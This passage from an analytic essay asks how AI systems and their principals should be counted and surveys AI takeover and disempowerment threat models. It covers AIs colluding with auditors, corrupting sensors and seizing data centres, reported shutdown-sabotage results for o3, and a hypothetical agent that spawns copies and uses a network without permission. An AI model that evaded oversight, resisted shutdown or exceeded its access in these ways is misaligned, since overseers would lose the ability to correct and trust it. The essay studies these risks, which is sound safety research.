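The weights rule gives one AI system here, and a rule based on reward gives three. The reward rule can also give the lower count. Suppose Claude and GPT take turns writing replies, and their trainers reward them as if they were one player. They share a context and a reward but have different weights and activations, so the weights rule gives two systems and the reward rule gives one.

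Even separate rewards do not fully separate the characters in the game of three colours. All three characters use the same processing of the transcript. Unless the trainers deliberately prevent it, each character's reward also shapes that processing, so most of what happens inside the model before the final step comes to serve all three.

Not every sense of "the same AI system" works as a counting rule. Counting by exact weights works because two sets of weights are either identical or not, so no cut-off is needed. Counting by pretraining run also works if each model descends from only one run. Counting by shared memory can fail, because copy A may share one store of notes with copy B and another with copy C, while B and C share none.

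### The grove and its trunks

Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from a single root system. A forester has reason to count the trunks, because cutting one down leaves the others standing, while someone interested in the genes or the roots would count one organism. Kulveit thinks individuality in AI is often closer to this than to individuality in people, whose body, mind and motives nearly always go together.

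The hard cases for Pando also arise for AI systems. Kulveit asks whether a cutting from Pando would still be part of it if planted elsewhere, and whether a branch from another aspen would become part of Pando if grafted on. A copy of a developer's weights given to another company is similar to the cutting. Under the weights rule, the copy is part of the original system, even if the two companies never communicate again.

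But weights are more like Pando's genes than its roots. The roots physically join the living trunks, while two running copies of a model exchange nothing through their weights, because running a model normally doesn't change them. Shared weights therefore explain why copies resemble one another, but they don't let one copy know what another is doing.

Shared weights also do not guarantee that copies have the same goals, and this is the weak point of counting by weights. Kulveit notes that the weights that produce the polite assistant Claude could also support a sneaky, mischievous character, whom he names Fraud. The rule would count an instance playing Claude and an instance playing Fraud as one system even while they worked against each other. Two copies playing the same character may also compete if their preferences refer to different users. Kulveit also thinks that developers could probably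 recreate a character quite faithfully by fine-tuning a different model, so that instances with different weights had much the same values.

Hubinger gave a reason to expect similar goals even across separate training runs, at least among misaligned systems. He thought that when alignment fails, training would tend to favour goals that are simpler or quicker to compute than what people want, and that similar training would favour similar goals. If he is right, the weights rule errs by counting too many systems as well as too few.

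A defender of the rule can reply that it is meant to track shared faults, not shared goals. But copies that share a fault may not all show it at once. Suppose the bank's model misbehaves only when a conversation contains a certain kind of request. If one conversation in a hundred contains it, about ten of the thousand copies will misbehave at a given moment, and the bank may notice and shut down the rest. If the trigger is instead a date, or a news story that every copy reads, all thousand may misbehave together. The bank has one set of weights in both cases, but the copies' contexts have more in common in the second.

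## The case for counting firms, states and owners

Suppose one of the bank's thousand copies wrongly freezes a customer's account. The customer has to complain to the bank, whether we count the copies as a thousand AI systems or as one. Under the *responsibility rule*, two instances belong to the same AI system if the same party is primarily answerable for what they do, and two people belong to the same principal if one institution answers for both. The argument for the rule is that preventing a disaster requires some party to act differently, so we should count the parties that a court can sue or a government can negotiate with.

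The rule needs the word "primarily" because several parties can be answerable for one instance. Srinivasan (2026) describes the usual picture of liability as a chain in which a developer builds an AI system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. "Has an answerable party in common with" therefore fails as a counting rule for the same reason that "has an employer in common with" does. In the earlier market, firm 2's Ash and firm 1's Ash share a developer, and firm 1's Ash and firm 1's Cedar share a client firm, but firm 2's Ash and firm 1's Cedar share neither. Naming one primary party for each instance, either the client firm or the developer, avoids the problem.

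### When an institution is one party

Critch and Krueger's condition for treating an institution as a single person is the natural starting point for counting the human side. Counting by this condition can give a different number of principals than counting by legal responsibility.

For example, a company's three directors might have to choose whether to launch a product, delay it or license it to a rival. Dana's order of preference is launch, delay, license. Emil's is delay, license, launch, and Fay's is license, launch, delay. By two votes to one, the board prefers launching to delaying, delaying to licensing, and licensing to launching. An AI system that offered the board two options at a time would get instructions that no person with consistent preferences would give, so the board fails the condition.

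Courts would still treat the company as one party. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that the law treats a corporation as a single actor even though its shareholders, managers and employees change. A corporation can be liable even when nobody knows which employee did wrong. The board could also meet Critch and Krueger's condition by letting the chair settle disputes before instructing the AI system, as long as the losing directors cannot instruct it separately.

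A state with rival agencies raises a similar problem. If the defence ministry and the intelligence service give their AI systems conflicting orders, the systems serve two principals in practice. A foreign government harmed by one of these systems will still hold the whole state responsible, and can demand that the state stop the harm without knowing which agency caused it. Counting the state as one actor works for that dispute, but it would mislead anyone trying to predict whether the two agencies' systems will obstruct each other.

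For two firms with the same owners, the counts are reversed. If the owners direct both firms closely towards one plan, Critch and Krueger's condition suggests that there is one principal. Legally, there are normally two, because a corporation is separate from its owners and affiliates. Courts can disregard that separation ("pierce the corporate veil") if a firm has too little capital, its owners mix its assets with their own, or it serves as a cover for fraud.

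This makes the responsibility rule easy to manipulate. An owner could split one firm into a hundred subsidiaries to create a hundred responsible parties without changing any of the machines. Veil piercing, in which a court holds the owner liable for a subsidiary's actions, is a partial remedy, but it comes only after the harm, once the court has had time to investigate.

### Dangers that no single team built

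Critch and Krueger also start with responsibility when they classify ways that AI technology could make human survival impossible. They first ask whether a single development team was primarily responsible for building the technology. If so, they then ask whether the team recognised how powerful the technology was, recognised the danger, and deployed it voluntarily. If no single team was responsible, they call the case *uncoordinated development* and skip these questions, which assume a team with shared knowledge and intentions.

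In their example, Group A deploys a powerful AI system for managing machine learning projects online. It lacks one key ability, so people can still control it. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to gain the missing ability. Humanity can no longer stop the system, and neither group created the danger alone. Even if some members of each group foresaw this, both groups might have had reasons to continue, much as countries keep emitting carbon for their own economic benefit.

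If we count by weights, only one AI system in this story becomes dangerous, and perhaps only one if we count by instance. Those counts would direct attention to Group A's system, but testing it alone before release might have revealed nothing wrong. Counting the groups shows that somebody has to check what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do together. But the example is awkward for the responsibility rule, because there is no primary party to which we could assign the resulting danger.

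Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, applied the same approach to all society-wide harms that AI might cause. They sorted risks by accountability because this helps show where new risks may arise and which policies might work. They noted that a classification can cover every case without being useful, for example by sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They ask their questions in order and assign each risk to the first type that fits.

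| Question | Answer that ends the search | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | No | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | No | Wilful indifference |
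| Were they mainly state actors? | No | Criminal weaponisation |
| Were they mainly state actors? | Yes | State weaponisation |

Critch and Russell criticised an earlier classification by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI system's creators share one intention. When several systems with different objectives are involved, there may be no shared intention. Their category for diffuse responsibility covers these cases, including the 2010 flash crash, which briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market.

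The first question can be hard to answer. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists publish a free algorithm that predicts facts about people. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested, some of those applicants steal because they cannot find work, and police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Critch and Russell classify this as "diffusion of responsibility". In another story, a free advice chatbot spreads until over half of people in their twenties use it, and groups of friends leave their jobs or universities together on its advice. They classify this as "bigger than expected", a category that assumes a unified creator. In both stories, the creators gave their software away and many others used it. The difference seems to be whether we hold the creators or the users accountable.

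The chatbot story also shows why counting the responsible parties cannot entirely replace the other counts. Critch and Russell point out that if one bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park is terribly crowded. They therefore want each copy to know roughly how many others are running. Even if one company is responsible for all the copies, it still has to count them to know what they should do.

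### The flash war

The responsibility rule works best for conflicts between states. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes two countries that each develop AI to monitor foreign weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, both program their systems to respond to any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, teams of people watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate. A malfunction misinforms one team, and the result is the same.

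Critch uses the two versions to illustrate a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Here the process is deterrence, in which each country responds to a major threat with one of its own. Critch told the story to draw attention away from individual agents, not to argue for counting states. But this kind of deterrence requires two parties that distrust each other, and only the responsibility rule consistently identifies them. To test this, the table lists variations of the story in which one system raises a false alarm.

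| Variation | AI systems by instance | By weights | By responsible party | Does the alarm start a war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country runs one copy of its own model | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Each country runs 1,000 copies of its own model | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Both countries run 1,000 copies of the same model | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| The countries unite under one command and keep both models | 2,000 | 2 | 1 | No, the two have no reason to attack each other |

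If both countries buy the same model, counting by weights changes the story from multi/multi to multi/single, even though the war is just as deadly. Counting by instance gives 2,000 AI systems both before and after the countries unite, so the count doesn't reflect the change that prevents the war.

The number of copies can still affect how often false alarms occur. Suppose each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each year, and any copy can trigger retaliation. A country with 1,000 copies then faces a yearly risk of about one in a thousand. Critch accepts that the war is partly an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But an error becomes a catastrophe only because the countries distrust each other and have no means of de-escalation. These explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. One country can build better detectors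 alone, while a de-escalation agreement needs both countries.

Even here, the classification depends on whether the two countries' retaliation systems are considered separately or together. Under Critch and Russell's questions, either system alone would probably fall under state weaponisation. The two together have no unified creator, so the war would be a case of diffuse responsibility.

### Thin and thick identity

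Holding a party responsible also requires evidence that its AI did the damage. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined case set in 2030. A user asks a Claude agent to improve a slow home internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, which work with a GPT-7 service, a group of small Qwen agents, Alexa and a network-mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude agent that approved the connection.

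*Thin identity* links each AI action to a human principal, such as the user or the developer. Courts need that link to compensate victims or judge negligence, and regulators need it to enforce licences. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the rules that make banks verify their customers. The link is hard to establish, partly because anyone who might be liable has a reason to hide it, and because launching another AI agent is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

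Some legal scholars think that holding people responsible is enough. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin point out that many laws make liability depend on intention, which current AI agents do not have in the way humans do. Balkin argues elsewhere that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay likewise argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or institutions without making the system a legal person. California has taken a step in this direction. Srinivasan notes that since January 2026, the state's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

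Arbel and colleagues think holding humans responsible is necessary but not enough. The principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful principal cannot monitor every decision, since the point of delegating is to avoid making them all. They draw a comparison with a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. The company may share the blame, but a legal system that could punish only the company would do little to deter an employee with private motives.

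Arbel and colleagues therefore also want *thick identity*, which sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the agent that misbehaved. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what her twin Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both to deter them. Arbel and colleagues propose finding such units with a psychological test based on shared beliefs and goals, but doubt that outsiders could apply it reliably.

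Their solution is the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would provide the two kinds of identity in different ways:

- For thin identity, its human owners must disclose who they are, and every action taken in its name needs a digital signature. A managing agent holds the master key and can issue limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the signature through these permissions to the A-corp and its owners. The owners normally risk only what they have invested, unless a court pierces the veil or they were themselves at fault.
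- For thick identity, the A-corp owns the money and computing power that its agents need. A fine therefore makes it harder for them to achieve their goals, whatever those goals are. The managing agent has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and A-corps whose agents work against one another should eventually run out of money.

Under this scheme, the number of copies running no longer affects which of the four cells a scenario falls into. One person who owns three A-corps is single/multi, and three independent people who jointly own one A-corp are multi/single.

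The argument for thick identity is weaker than the argument for thin identity. It is a prediction about how markets would behave, and Arbel and colleagues accept that managing agents will sometimes trust the wrong partners. They expect badly organised A-corps to fail and disappear, but this would happen too late if the first serious failure is a global catastrophe. They reply that other A-corps would benefit from a stable legal order and so have a reason to resist an agent that turned against it. This assumes that most A-corps would not join the revolt, which is doubtful if many of them run on models with the same hidden fault.

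Thin identity requires less speculation, but registration must be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check beforehand who owns it. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents, which would have to pay for the harm those agents cause. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support that liability rule but object that the bill provides no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners. A victim could then have a valid claim without knowing which company to sue.

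## The case for counting separate aims, or for not relying on a count

In the flash war, uniting the two countries under one command prevents the war because their systems no longer have a reason to attack each other. This suggests counting AI systems by their aims, regardless of who owns them or which weights they run on. Other researchers describe dangers that arise whether there is one AI system or many, which raises the question of whether we need a count.

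### Different values or likely conflict

Daniel Kokotajlo and a participant he addressed as Brian debated the meaning of "multipolar" in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Brian expected developers to train several advanced AIs with different values and loyalties, which could then watch one another. He compared this to how dictators protect themselves against coups. Everyone who works for a dictator may want him gone, but nobody wants to rebel first, because the others may report the rebel to save themselves.

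Kokotajlo thought the AIs would probably cooperate too well for people to keep control by playing them off against each other. He also thought a unipolar outcome was likely. He put the chance at 50 to 90 per cent that a serious failure to cooperate would be ruled out, either because one AI or "copy-clan" would be far enough ahead of the rest or because the leading AIs would at least have similar enough values and worldviews.

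Brian used "multipolar" differently, to mean only that different agents have nontrivially different values, even if their bargaining never breaks down. He made an exception for AIs that merge into a single compromise agent. His definition makes multipolar outcomes common if, as he thought, even tiny differences in training data could change an AI's values. He noted that people are almost clones of one another and still disagree a great deal.

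Kokotajlo replied that people care about the distinction because they worry about conflict, so the definition should depend on whether conflict is a significant possibility. He agreed that under Brian's definition a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not. Much of their apparent disagreement about the future was therefore about how to count.

Brian added that the count depends on how closely we look. We normally treat the United States as one actor, but it consists of 330 million people with different values. Even one person has conflicting emotions and intuitions. Similarly, many AIs with somewhat different values could set up a common government, and we could call that arrangement unipolar. But he conceded that we are more inclined to speak of many entities when conflict between them is a significant possibility, which he said led back to Kokotajlo's definition.

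The American example also shows that a rule based on conflict has to specify which conflict. The United States is one party in a trade dispute with China but many parties in an election. Kokotajlo's later estimate of about ten minds, which he gave to Rodriguez, is closer to Brian's definition than to his own, because it groups copies by shared values and would be the same if the minds never fought.

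### One agent or eighteen

Arbel and colleagues propose a test for thick identity that considers beliefs as well as aims. Their principle of *psychological individuation* counts each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one AI agent. They trace the idea to John Locke, who on their reading held that mental states belong to the same thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way a mind's states do. The AI does not have to be conscious, as long as a group of processes behaves as if it were rationally pursuing a goal.

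The test is hard to apply to the seventeen Claude copies in Arbel and colleagues' story about the slow home internet connection. They ask whether the copies are one agent, seventeen, or eighteen with the original, and think it is very difficult to find the bundles in such a swarm. Suppose all the copies want to speed up the user's connection, but one has read that a nearby network is private and another that it is open to the public. It is then unclear whether to count them as one agent because they share a desire or as several because their beliefs are incompatible.

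Outsiders also have to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Some indirect evidence comes from Palisade Research, which tested whether models would resist being shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the message may have increased resistance just by drawing attention to survival, so the result is weak evidence that copies form one agent.

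The question already affects company policy. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown are a safety risk. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise can make an AI accept shutdown only if what Anthropic preserves shares that AI's goals. If an instance's goal is to finish one user's task itself, ending the conversation defeats that goal even though the weights survive.

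### When conflict decides the count

Arbel and colleagues also imagine two Claude instances, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Each might be fairly happy with any flight, or they might fight over the destination. We can add a third instance that wants the user to travel but does not mind where. It is not in serious conflict with either of the others, but they may be in serious conflict with each other. "Not in serious conflict with" is therefore not an equivalence relation, so we cannot use it directly to sort the three into separate groups.

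One fix is to group agents that have exactly the same opponents. The Istanbul and Copenhagen instances oppose only each other, and the third opposes nobody, so there are three systems. Two opponents can never be in the same group, because each is on the other's list of opponents but not on its own.

A more serious problem, circularity, remains after this repair. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two firms' AI systems will fight. If she counts them as two because they might fight, she cannot then cite the count as a reason to expect a fight. She needs other evidence, such as each system's aims, whether they can make binding agreements, and whether each can check what the other is doing. Kokotajlo's definition is still useful as a label for her conclusion, but a count used as evidence has to rest on something she can establish beforehand, such as values, weights or ownership.

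The problem affects arguments about whether several AI powers would be safer than one. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several would be safer, unless the AIs fought persistently and people became civilian casualties. Their argument needs a definition of "multipolar" that leaves open whether the AIs will fight. Under Kokotajlo's definition, a world of several AIs with no significant prospect of conflict would be unipolar, so the safest of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's multipolar outcomes would count as unipolar.

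Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main thought experiment also depends on the count. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10 per cent chance of being on humanity's side. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be. The chance that at least one of ten AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, if their values are independent, but still 10 per cent if they are copies with the same values. One friendly AI in ten might also be too few to protect people, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves refer to a "critical mass".

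They also model how many AIs are likely to survive. The first powerful AI tries to disable any rival before the rival has a defence ready. If an attack takes time A to prepare, a defence takes time D, and the second AI is behind by time L, the first AI ends up alone when A < L + D. For example, if A is 30 days, D is 3 days and L is 15 days, the second AI has its defence ready on day 18 and survives.

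The first AI attacks because others might stop it from carrying out its plans. It has no such reason to attack a copy that wants the same outcome, however quickly it could do so. Anyone who uses the model must therefore already know which AIs have different aims. This avoids circular reasoning because the model assumes the aims and uses them to work out the number of survivors.

### Dangers that arise under any count

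Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, warns that training could produce AI systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. He thinks this concern applies whether the reasoning happens "within a single computer" or across an economy of interacting agents. If AI progress is fast enough, he expects essentially the same problems to occur inside one AI lab instead of across the world. Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes can reach the same outcome through different agents, which is another reason to doubt that the count is decisive.

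Joe Carlsmith made a similar point about his 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Clarke and Martin had linked his analysis to only one of their seven takeover stories, part 2 of *What failure looks like*. Rohin Shah commented that it applied to all seven, though he thought this was arguable for the multipolar ones. Carlsmith agreed, saying he had meant the analysis to cover both unipolar and multipolar cases, as long as the misaligned systems end up seeking power and this leads to existential catastrophe.

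That condition assumes that the systems succeed. A critic can accept that such a catastrophe is equally bad under any count and still think that several rival AIs are less likely to cause one. Aschenbrenner (2021) raised this objection in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, his review of Carlsmith's report. He expected competition to restrain misaligned AIs as it restrains Amazon or China. He thought many AIs could gradually disempower humanity through deception only if their alignment failed in a very correlated way and they deceived people together from the start.

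Carlsmith answered that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans as a whole, even though no single human has taken over the world and human institutions compete and hold one another in check. He also imagined several AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be evenly matched and restrain one another, while people and the institutions that serve them could no longer compete with any of the AIs. People lose control of this world, although it is multipolar by Brian's definition.

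Carlsmith's argument also doesn't require the AIs to work together. He thinks misalignment would be correlated because, if nobody knew how to build aligned systems of this kind, everyone who built one would build a misaligned one. He would then expect a lot of deception without a common plan.

The number of AIs alone does not determine whether people are safe. Aschenbrenner's conclusion also requires that people, together with the AI they control, remain strong enough to compete. Carlsmith thinks they could do this either by building aligned AI as capable as the misaligned kind or by keeping other advantages, such as control of computing hardware and existing military power. He thinks those other advantages would mostly be a temporary fix, if they worked at all. Aschenbrenner trusts them more, partly because governments can physically stop shipments of computer chips.

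### Why remedies can still differ

Even if people can lose control under any count, the danger can be larger, or easier to prevent, under some counts than others, so single/single and multi/multi problems can need different remedies. Christiano suggests that avoiding end-to-end optimisation, in which one training process tunes a whole system for its final result, may make influence-seeking less likely to emerge, because people could better understand and control the system's reasoning. But he thinks that once it has emerged, a messy, distributed world gives it more opportunities to spread. Splitting one large system into many could therefore help prevent influence-seeking, but also help it spread if it emerges anyway.

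The stage of the scenario matters for other dangers too. In the discussion with Shah and Carlsmith, either Clarke or Martin replied that risks peculiar to many agents, such as conflict between AIs, generally arise only after society already contains many misaligned AIs. Better alignment methods would help prevent that situation regardless of the number of systems. If prevention failed, people would also need ways to stop the AIs from fighting each other, which would be pointless if there were only one.

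Some remedies work only if the AIs have different aims. Carlsmith thinks people should try to reward AIs for truthfully exposing one another's deception, although he again expects this to be a temporary fix at best. The reward would be much less useful with seventeen copies that all wanted the deception to succeed. Someone counting instances would expect seventeen possible informants, but the copies' shared aim suggests there would be none.

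Even a remedy that sets AIs against each other may require progress on the single/single problem. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, for example by countering its hacking or disinformation. Carlsmith replied that if the defending AI is also misaligned, its owners must control its opportunities and incentives before they can rely on it to fight as they wish. They will also be tempted to give it more autonomy and resources so that it wins.

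## Gradual loss of control to proxies, recounted

Carlsmith's click-maximising AIs take control from people without cooperating with one another or planning a takeover. Part I of *What failure looks like* describes a whole society losing control in a similar way. Christiano wrote it as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system surprises its creators.

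### Getting what we can measure

Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. That requires understanding why advice would lead to good results.

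A police force can more easily reduce reported crime than actual crime, and a financial adviser can more easily increase a client's wealth on paper than the client's real control over resources. This gap between measured and real results already exists, but Christiano expects machine learning to widen it by testing huge numbers of strategies against whatever people can measure quickly.

People give AI systems *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want. The proxies work at first but later diverge from the original goals.

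| Who uses the AI | Proxy | What eventually improves the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors | Apparent impact of their money | Advisers who convince them that they have had an impact |
| Police | Few complaints, and a public that reports feeling safe | Suppressing complaints and hiding failures |
| Legislators | Seeming to solve problems | Weakening people's ability to notice problems |

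For a while, people notice these failures and fix them by choosing better proxies or banning particular kinds of manipulation. As the economy becomes more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs themselves, so they automate that work too. But an AI system that designs better proxies by trial and error needs its own measure of success. A police force might replace its count of complaints with a survey of residents, use AI to choose the survey questions, and judge that AI by whether the mayor likes the results. Christiano expects that millions of systems pursuing simple goals will eventually work against any large attempt at repair.

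There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense the problem, but their campaigns for reform are poorly directed. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Experts disagree about whether the situation is bad, because people do get richer for a while and the harm resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. Human influence fades without a takeover, unless the influence-seeking systems of Part II cause a sudden collapse.

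### A more careful society

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a society that handles AI more competently than he expects real societies to. In the story, alignment is also harder, and the outcome worse, than he expects. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the objective developers train for, which the systems learn correctly.

In this story, AI runs factories, investment and defence, and people can no longer evaluate its designs, so they judge it by results. The early failures are easy to recognise. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports excellent results despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after finding they can corrupt its communications to make everything look fine.

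People respond sensibly by heavily penalising any system whose fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that a hundred others would record an attempt to tamper with one. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious even a year later. Passing these checks is a far better proxy than the ones in Part I, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have.

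But machines also build and run the checks. Eventually people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system, which has been trained in a way that keeps trouble out of its reports. Some auditors always find that nothing is wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always find a problem but can never demonstrate it in a way that people understand. People could have shut everything down earlier, but a country that did so without China doing the same would have become militarily irrelevant.

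The checks finally fail without any report showing it. Machines destroy or corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the training data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Part I has no such seizure, and people there may remain alive and prosperous as their influence dwindles. Christiano set the 2021 story in a world that takes about three years to go from slightly strange to completely transformed. He thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

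### Recounting the two stories

Clarke and Martin called both stories multipolar. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise labels gradual loss of control "multi-agent", because no single agent causes it through a single event. Christiano did not assign either story to one of the four cells. Which cell each story belongs in depends on the counting rule and on where the story takes place.

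| Setting | Counting rule | Cell | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across society | Instance | multi/multi | Many institutions each run their own copies |
| Across society | Responsible firm or institution | multi/multi | Each institution answers for its own AI |
| Across society, with one rented model family | Family | multi/single | The institutions are separate, but their models have a common origin |
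| Inside one lab | Instance | single/multi | One lab runs many copies |
| Inside one lab | Family | single/single | All the lab's copies belong to one family |

The last two rows cover Christiano's variant for very fast AI progress, assuming that the lab is united enough to count as one principal and uses only one family.

The multi/single label is fragile. If one small police force trains its own model while every other institution rents models from the same family, the family rule gives two systems and the story is multi/multi again, though the danger is almost unchanged. The share of important decisions that depend on the largest family would be more informative than the label.

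Counting by aims gives different answers for different versions of the 2021 story. In the main version, the machines all try to keep bad news out of the reports, so one could argue that they are a single system. Christiano also describes a variant in which each AI cares only about the training data that reaches some copy of itself. Such an AI needs to seize only the hardware that runs that copy, rather than control every sensor at once. These AIs' aims refer to different copies, so they count as separate systems.

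### Why the proxy fails under any count

Suppose a police force wants the strategy that most reduces reported crime. A strategy can work by reducing actual crime, by discouraging people from reporting it, or both. Assume these two effects vary independently across strategies, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the average result of choosing the strategy that reduces reports the most.

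| Strategies tried | Apparent improvement | Real improvement | False improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap between the measure and reality triples as the search gets larger. The number of AI systems searching makes no difference if they pool their results. One system that tries a million strategies picks the same strategy as a thousand systems that try a thousand each and then compare their best ones. If the thousand systems never compared results, each would choose a less extreme strategy, and the average gap would be 2.3.

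This model is milder than Christiano's story because a larger search still reduces actual crime. Things get worse in absolute terms only if the strategies that score best also do damage, as when police coerce citizens into withdrawing complaints.

### What changes with the count

The pressure not to stop depends on the number of principals. In the 2021 story, each country keeps going because it fears that the other won't stop. As in the flash war, using the same model family would not remove this pressure. If only one lab is involved, its managers can halt the work without a treaty. They may hesitate because of a rival lab, but that lab then counts as a second principal.

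Whether the AI systems fail at the same time depends more on what they have in common. In the 2021 story, the takeover stays hidden only if every relevant sensor fails. As in the earlier market of three model families, that is far more likely when the systems share their faults.

Using a hundred model families to guard the sensors would not necessarily make the failures independent. The systems in Christiano's scenario all learn that a bad report leads to a penalty, so each has a reason to let the sensors fail, whatever its weights. Counting by family would give a hundred systems here and leave out the main reason they fail together.

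Having several systems also creates a chance that one will expose another, but this protects people only while they can still check the accusation. In the multi/single version, an auditor that shares the factory's model may also share its blind spots. But in Christiano's story, the factory and its auditors collude because both benefit from a good report, and unrelated models could do the same. The sceptical auditors do raise alarms, but these achieve nothing because people can't tell a true alarm from a false one.

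### Losing influence when each system serves its user

The AI systems in Christiano's scenario pursue the wrong objectives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI systems did not have this fault and made no coordinated attempt to seize power.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025) gives the shortest version of the argument, which is that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because people are useful to them. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and listen to them. That reason weakens if the state is funded by taxes on AI companies instead. Culture has had a similar limit, because beliefs that left their followers unable to work or survive would tend to disappear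 with them. Once machines can do the work and produce the culture, harmful beliefs can spread without this check.

On this account, economic growth is a proxy. It has been a fairly good measure of human welfare because people did most of the work and received much of the income, but it becomes less accurate as AI replaces them. The three areas also affect one another. Citizens might use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use those profits to change the law and public opinion.

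The process could start while people still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams outperform people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, important work will gradually move away from those values even though a human is still nominally in charge.

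*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that many reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge and reverse decisions. It counts the resulting loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

### Can humanity be one principal?

If each user or institution counts as a principal, gradual disempowerment is multi/multi whether AI systems are counted by instance or by firm. If they are counted by model family and everyone rents the same model, it is multi/single. If humanity counts as one principal, the same scenario is single/multi or single/single, and it looks like an ordinary failure to control what one has delegated.

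Humanity does not meet Critch and Krueger's condition for counting an institution as one person, because it has no way to settle its disagreements and issue a single set of instructions. We can still measure how much control humanity has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A group can have or lose this kind of control without being anyone's principal.

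Grouping everyone together also hides who loses control. Suppose a few dozen executives and heads of state keep full control of the world's AI while everyone else loses all influence. Humanity has kept control of its AI if we count it as one principal, but about eight billion people have lost control if we count each person separately. The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues depends on this difference.

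### Disempowerment or concentrated power?

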